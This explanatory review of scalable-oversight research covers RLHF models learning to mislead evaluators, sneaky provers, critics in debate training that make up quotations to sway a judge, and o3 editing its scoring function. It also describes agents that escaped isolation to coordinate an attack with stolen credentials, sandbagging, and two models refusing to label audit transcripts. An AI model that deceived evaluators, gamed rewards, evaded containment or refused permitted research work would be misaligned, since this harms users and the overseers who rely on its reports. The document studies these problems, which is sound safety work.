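In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for reward hacking that fools people. They trained small, 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. On QuALITY, the story questions used in many debate experiments, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. On programming problems, it wrote a Python solution.

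Asking people for a verdict at every training step would cost too much, so the researchers automated the rewards. For the stories, they used one reward model trained on people's earlier verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. For the programs, they based the rewards on the two easiest tests for each problem, because programmers in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple tests per program.

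People then judged answers from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

| Task | What the reward imitated | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
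| Story questions | General user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. One incorrect program from a trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the same model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set, and its code was clear enough for people to find the mistake.

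Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report "major bugs" that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that these experiments demonstrate it under ordinary RLHF. The table is still decent evidence that people can miss the errors of a model trained on a bad reward, but it isn't good evidence of how much standard training misleads them.

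### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to mislead, but it can make a model's solutions unreadable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family for right answers to grade-school maths problems. The model became very accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, began solving each problem in several ways, and ended up largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

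The team then trained the model in rounds with a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The larger model, the prover, was then rewarded for solutions that the verifier scored highly. In its "helpful" role these solutions had to be correct, and in its "sneaky" role they had to be wrong. The next verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions, so tricks that had fooled an earlier verifier tended to stop working.

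Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Its mistakes went from obvious nonsense to subtle errors, such as an equation that mistranslates one phrase of the question. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people could judge its solutions as easily at the end as before training. But it never became as accurate as the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a legibility tax.

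It is encouraging that people benefited at all, because the solutions had been optimised only for a verifier built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. But the method failed when the verifier was ten times smaller than that, and when it was as large as the prover. People also seem to have got worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training both the prover and the verifier also requires an answer key.

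A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), uses one model to solve the problem and trains another, a translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The rewritten solutions looked easier to follow and the system lost no accuracy, but nobody has yet measured whether people can judge them better.

### Training debaters against each other

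Debate training doesn't need an answer key, because the judge's verdicts serve as the rewards. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had a small Llama model debate copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies.

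Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The debaters had learned to quote nearly twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters that did best with the judge used in training also did best with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned some quirks of the judge they trained with.

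Rebuttals contributed little here too. Judge accuracy was 77% with full debates and 75% with two cases written independently. Arnesen and colleagues also warn that stronger debaters might learn to win with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate. A model with 8 billion parameters was probably too weak to show what intensive training against a judge can do.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much tougher test at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace people's. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Flash-Lite as the judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers used the correct answers only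 for measurement.

Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favoured its solution, and the critic received the rest, so six favourable verdicts gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than in the version with no critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The gain from adding a critic is small, but accuracy also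 stayed near its peak as training went on. That matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic's behaviour is less reassuring. In one version it was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it almost never conceded, because it got no reward for conceding. In early trials with no limit on length, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer fixed this but left little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and wrote in capitals. Letting the solver write a rebuttal then helped, although the solver also started writing in capitals.

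Kenton and colleagues think that players will learn to hack the judge during debate training unless designers restrict them. They point to a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, on which their model was already close to its limit, which may explain part of the difference.

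Another test suggests that the judge limited the critic's progress. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for giving verdicts that matched the answer key. But it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and it had trouble getting the judge, whose verdicts were noisy and hard to change, to accept the errors it found.

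### Whether more accurate models make their errors easier to catch

A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder for a judge to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures this with "error verifiability", which is how well a model's explanation helps a reader tell whether its answer is right.

Plain accuracy would give too high a score to a rater who accepts every answer, so the researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater who saw only the answer judged it correctly. They then measure how often a rater who also sees the explanation is correct in each group, and average the four rates. A rater who accepts every answer scores 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing.

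Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models through post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points, while verifiability changed little and in places fell. After one model had learned from example answers, its explanations helped the rater catch 71.7% of the wrong answers to grade-school maths problems that had fooled the rater at first. After the next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, that share fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training makes every explanation more fluent, including the bad ones.

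They also compared seven models on five sets of maths and factual questions, and the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest. A less worrying explanation is that strong models get the easy questions right, so most of their remaining errors are on hard ones, where mistakes are harder to spot whichever model makes them. Sorting answers by the rater's first verdict only partly corrects for this. The same effect could account for some of the decline during post-training.

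The raters were three small language models. In a study with 19 undergraduates, the models agreed moderately well with the students about answers that came with explanations, which gives some support for using them as raters. The explanations didn't help the students, who judged 83.6% of answers correctly without them and 80.9% with them.

Rewriting the explanations in a simpler, more structured or more professional style lowered the scores on the grade-school problems for every model tested. Making the explanation sound doubtful when the model was unsure hardly helped, because the models often didn't know when they were wrong. New information did help:

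- **In maths**, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08.
- **On factual questions**, that method had no consistent benefit. Having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09.

The fact-checking method needs a checker that already knows more than the model under review, which is just what scalable oversight can't assume.

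### Judging a criticism instead of a whole answer

Debate rests on the hope that each objection is easier to judge than the claim it attacks. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that studied RLHF) tested this by giving 32 Chinese graduates multiple-choice exam questions. Some people answered alone. Others read two people's answers, wrote a critique comparing them and then gave their own answer. Others read the answers and two such critiques, criticised the critiques and then answered.

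In school maths, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% over these three stages. The person at the third stage could draw on four other people's work, so a fairer comparison is a majority vote among five people working alone, which was right 82% of the time. Criticising critiques beat that vote by nine points in maths and by two to five points in the other four subjects. Each subject had 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 points.

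People were far more accurate when AI models wrote the answers and critiques than when working alone. Adding a third level of criticism lowered their accuracy in three of four tests. Models that did everything themselves gained little from criticising critiques. Given one right and one wrong answer to compare, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer 42% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 56%. Both models are old, and neither was specially trained in criticism.

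Everyone in this experiment still had to answer the question, so it tests whether reading more criticism helps people answer, but doesn't directly test whether one criticism is easier to judge than one answer. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to testing that. The same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions to research-level maths problems and 0.90 when it judged individual alleged errors in them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

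In their method, a proposer splits a solution into parts and searches each part, as well as the whole, for possible errors. A validator then receives the problem, the full solution and one alleged error, and decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. The validator judges each alleged error 16 times. If it rates any one error as serious in enough of those judgments, the method rejects the solution.

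The method is meant to save experts' time without discarding rare good ideas, so the researchers cap the share of valid solutions it may wrongly reject and then count how many invalid ones it filters out. With a 5% cap and a fairly weak open model, gpt-oss-120b, the method did much better than repeated votes on the whole solution.

| Problems | Invalid solutions rejected by voting | By checking alleged errors | With a trained validator |
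|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, a university maths contest | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, a set of model-written solutions | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research-level maths | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, the two-step check would have left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting, or 57% fewer with a trained validator. The savings are greatest when valid solutions are rare. Based on the Putnam figures, if one candidate in 20 is valid, an expert would read about 13 candidates for every valid one after voting, seven after the two-step check and three after the check with a trained validator.

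Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same problems they used for the test, which probably inflates the results somewhat. The training also relied on answer keys. Any error alleged in a valid solution counted as unfounded, and a model with access to the reference answer decided which errors in invalid solutions were serious. The models that wrote the solutions were not trained to get past the validator, so the figures don't show how well it would resist a model that was trying to.

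The team also used the method, this time with leading commercial models, to review 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Human experts confirmed that it had found mistakes in all 11, although the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. The method also served as the checker in a system that proved three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other areas of mathematics. An expert can confirm a reported error in a new paper without an answer key, but nobody knows how many errors the method missed.

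### When there is no answer key

All of these training experiments measured accuracy on questions with known answers. In the debate experiments, the judge alone determined the rewards, but the researchers still needed the answer key to tell whether the debaters were informing the judge or misleading it.

On open-ended work, a developer might replace the answer key with a rubric, a list of features that a good answer should have. Suppose a rubric for policy memos gives a point for considering objections. A model can earn that point by finding and answering the best objection, or by putting a weak one under the right heading. The easy tests in the RLHF study worked much like a two-item rubric. In that study, the full set of about 34 tests per problem exposed programs that passed only the simple ones, but a policy memo has no equivalent set of hidden tests.

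The experiment closest to testing open-ended work trained a model on Chatbot Arena preferences, which come from whatever users choose to ask. After training, people approved 9.4 points more of its answers to story questions, but the answers were barely more correct. This result comes from the disputed study, and the researchers could detect the problem only because the story questions had an answer key. The study by Kirgis and colleagues offers a hint about open-ended work. Its research agents already responded to AI reviewers' criticism by adding caveats, and they would probably have added even more if the reviews had been training rewards.

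Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether their results transfer to tasks without verifiable answers. They expect a model judge to find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when a question has no objectively true answer. But maths had its own disadvantage in their experiment, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Finding a flaw in the reasoning wasn't enough, and the judge might still have to solve the problem. Under a rubric based on whether the reasoning is sound, a critic could win by pointing to one bad step.

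Developers could look for reward hacking on ambiguous tasks by having a panel of experts who aren't involved in the training grade a sample of the model's work at intervals. If the judge's scores rise while the panel's don't, the model is probably learning to please the judge. As with sandwiching, this works only where the experts agree. On a question like assisted dying, a model that learned to win over its judge might just be learning that judge's values.

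## Critics in daily use: code review, peer review and investigations

When people use a critic in everyday work, there is usually no answer key to score it against. Developers can record what people do with its comments, but this is only indirect evidence that the comments are right.

OpenAI has published usage data for a code reviewer that builds on the CriticGPT research. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which someone normally reviews before it is added. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive.

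These figures suggest that people find the reviewer useful, but they don't measure how often it is right. Programmers may change a line because complying is quicker than arguing, and they often make the change with help from Codex, the same OpenAI model that wrote the comment. They also probably ignored some correct comments, so the reviewer's accuracy could be above or below 52.7%. In addition, OpenAI is reporting on its own product. Google's pilot with content moderators did measure precision and recall.

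Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes later need a bug fix. This measure is closer to what matters, but they give no number, and better code from newer models could also explain the drop.

### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI deliberately lets the reviewer miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms. Developers tend to bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, and a reviewer whose comments nobody reads catches nothing. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth more than it costs, and they calculate its value as:

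(chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a bug would waste an hour if it slipped through, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does further damage equivalent to ten lost minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 15 minutes on average (30 − 10 − 5). One with a 20% chance loses 6 minutes (12 − 10 − 8), so the reviewer should keep quiet. A reviewer who withheld a hundred such comments would leave about 20 real bugs unreported. Pointing out a typo that would waste five minutes isn't worthwhile even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes ten.

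Developers can change this balance with written instructions, but the quantities in the formula are hard to estimate. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers, hired to grade the comments, struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Several times, Trębacz also thought a comment on familiar code was wrong and found that it was right only after an hour of digging. In the example above, an hour of checking would use up everything the comment saved.

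Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. Suppose a change divides by the length of a list. A reviewer that sees only that line might warn of a crash on an empty list, although a function in another file already rejects empty lists. If the reviewer can open the other file, it can drop the warning, and if it can run the program, it can test it on an empty list. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole codebase and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved it again.

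OpenAI trains the deployed code reviewer separately from the automated checks that reward Codex during training. Those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, because no developer has to read them. They can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended.

### When the same model writes and reviews

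Codex can help by reviewing code that it also wrote. In a controlled test, the reviewer found a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. But when Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's budget, its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

That test covered only problems that an earlier reviewing model had raised and people had confirmed. If Codex has a blind spot, it could write a bug and miss it in review without losing points on the test.

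In daily use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Developers act on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human work. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could mean that its comments on Codex's code are less often right, or that people are less careful with code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge there is no clean way to measure whether a model is learning to avoid its own checks.

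Developers have also begun to rely on the reviewer, and according to Trębacz, some may assume that code is safe to release once the reviewer approves it. That would be a mistake with any reviewer, especially one that leaves out its less certain findings. OpenAI tracks how many problems get past review, though it can count only those that someone eventually notices. Trębacz said that over-reliance was not yet a prominent problem.

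A logic bug breaks an unwritten rule about how a program should behave, often without causing a crash, so it can go unnoticed for years. For example, an online shop might accept the same voucher twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. This is encouraging for ordinary code review, but the reviewer still has to work out what the unwritten rule is.

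### What a checked proof leaves open

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including ones that no reviewer or tester would think of. Proofs about real programs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

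The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) run to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read. Nobody needs to read them all, because a small program can check them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that a language model's mistakes do little harm here, since the program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The program is close to an ideal judge because neither fatigue nor persuasive writing affects its verdicts.

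The checker establishes only that the proof supports the stated property. In this project, the property came from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved each test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The result holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

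This guarantee is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. But a library function could still crash if none of the 239 tests calls it, and a function can give wrong answers without crashing. For example, a version of the averaging function that returned zero for every list would pass a no-crash proof.

To rule that out, someone could state a stronger property, such as "the result is the sum divided by the count". That still doesn't define the result for an empty list, where the count is zero. The function could return zero, return nothing or report an error, and each choice could suit some program. A proof checker can't make this choice, because it depends on what the function's users need.

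Specifications, the precise statements of what a program should do, are often wrong even when experts write them carefully. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing code together with proofs in Lean, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. A program could satisfy one of these specifications and still not do what the task asked. The benchmark's scoring also failed when a model's specification and the official one expressed different but defensible readings of the same task. Writing a specification can therefore involve ambiguity that checking a proof against it does not.

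Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move from writing proofs to defining the right specification. Wayne (2026) similarly points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that users of TLA+, a language for describing and checking system designs, must state a property before they can verify it. A critic could help with the specification by looking for an input on which the stated property allows a surprising result, such as an average of zero for a list of tens, and asking the programmer whether that is acceptable. The programmer could answer without reading any of the proof.

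Mistakes can also lie in parts of a system that the proof doesn't cover. The programmer kirancodes ran fuzz tests on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run. Category Labs, which is verifying its blockchain software, warns in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* that a proof about a design misses any place where the code departs from it. When the company proved properties of the code itself, one proof exposed a bug that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. Review and proof can therefore each catch problems that the other misses.

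### Errors and merit in scientific papers

Reviewers can check many claims in a scientific paper, such as whether a number in the abstract matches the results, but they often disagree about whether the paper deserves publication, as the two NeurIPS experiments showed. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested AI reviewers on both kinds of question, using 165 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference.

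Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers and confirmed that a reader could detect each one from the rest of the paper. For one type of error, Alharbi changed a result in the abstract, for instance from a 2.25-fold speed-up to a 2.5-fold one, but left the correct figure in the results section. Two AI models reviewed the papers and found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, figures and claims.

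In ordinary reviews, the models never detected a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Showing the models the figures made them find fewer errors and give higher scores. When models had seen only the text, half of their reviews still described figures.

When the models read only the text, their scores were also of little use to an editor, because they hardly differed between the worst and best papers. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted papers 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

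The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their low detection rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. Nie and colleagues, for example, used leading models to find real mistakes in mathematical preprints. Alharbi also did not test whether people could find the inserted errors, and busy human reviewers might have missed many of them. Another weakness is that Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether each review had found an error, although Alharbi agreed with 92.1% of a sample of 63 of its judgments.

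A less ambitious use of AI is to criticise the reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with this at ICLR 2025. About half of the conference's 44,831 reviews were selected for AI feedback. An hour after submitting a review, the reviewer privately received suggestions on comments that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper.

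The system used several copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two drafted suggestions independently and a third merged them. A fourth, the critic, removed any that were inaccurate or trivial, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The suggestions also had to pass automated tests before the reviewer saw them. The whole process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Some reviews in the selected group got no suggestions, mostly because they didn't need any. Even if no one had revised those reviews, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22%, so the suggestions had an effect.

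In a study by Thakkar and colleagues, two researchers blindly compared 100 revised reviews with the originals and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The reviews all came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. The result shows that adopting the advice tended to improve a review, but the 89% figure does not apply to reviews in general.

Better-written reviews don't necessarily contain better judgments. One reviewer complained that a paper considered too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The authors then had something specific to answer, but the reviewer may not have thought any harder about the paper.

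Other suggestions corrected factual mistakes in reviews. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The suggestion pointed out that one of the paper's tables already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Such corrections were rare because Thakkar and colleagues required the system to be certain of the mistake and to quote the passage that proved it. Like OpenAI, they accepted that the system would miss some errors in order to avoid false alarms.

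The average change in reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one reviewer in the selected group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. These results don't count against the system, since it never commented on whether a paper was good. The experiment supports using a critic to make reviews clearer, but it doesn't show whether a critic can make decisions about papers more accurate.

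### Reading the records of 1,300 agents

Investigators may use AI because there is too much material for people to read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

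The team gave most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits provided by OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls the analysis agents "often unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect they missed other errors.

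The researchers tried to check the agents' work by hand, but short transcript extracts were often hard to interpret without a great deal of context, and the agents' own reports were long and confusing. The researchers therefore had to accept much of what the agents reported. They knew this was risky but did not have time to do much about it, whereas over-reliance is usually a failure to check something that one could have checked.

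Some questions were easier to check. To find out whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had sent it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, which the researchers used to test their method for estimating when the other actions happened.

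There was no such test for questions about what the attacking agents intended, and the analysis of those questions was biased. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive in its summary. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

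The researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, which made matters worse. It suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board the attackers were using to coordinate. Semafor compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job. Both agents were copies of the same model.

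The analysis agents could also have lied. About 5% of the attackers were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have detected any. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators and the researcher who proposed sandwiching, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) and gave the same assessment as METR.

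METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But no human team could have read that much in six days, so without the agents the analysis would have been far less complete.

### How often AI auditors are right

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), Hall and Thompson measured how much known misbehaviour AI auditors catch, which METR's investigators could not do. They asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, to find the misbehaviour in an earlier METR collection of agent transcripts that people had already labelled. When Hall and Thompson allowed false alarms on 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

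In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 was given a programming problem and edited the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass. It said so in its reasoning. The sandbagging cases are less natural, because researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. An agent that hid its abilities for its own reasons might be harder to catch.

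Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for jobs that require catching nearly every case. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with the error rates above would flag 80 of them, miss the other 20, and wrongly flag 495 transcripts that contain none, so only 14% of its flags would be right.

The same flags can still give a good estimate of how common sandbagging is. The auditor flags 5.75% of all transcripts, and correcting for its error rates gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.01, or 1%, which is correct. This requires knowing the error rates precisely. If the auditor's false alarm rate on innocent transcripts is really 5.5%, the same calculation gives about 1.7%. This error matters much less when misbehaviour is common. If 20% of transcripts contained sandbagging, the estimate would be 20.5%.

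Measuring the error rates requires a hand-labelled sample that resembles the transcripts the auditor will read. METR's investigators had no labelled sample from the attack. They also needed more than a yes or no for each transcript, because they were trying to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done together and why.

Hall and Thompson also wanted to test two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. The researchers are starting to study whether a model is biased when it audits another model from the same company. METR's investigation involved this kind of audit, because an OpenAI model read the attackers' records and about 95% of the attackers were copies of another, unreleased OpenAI model.
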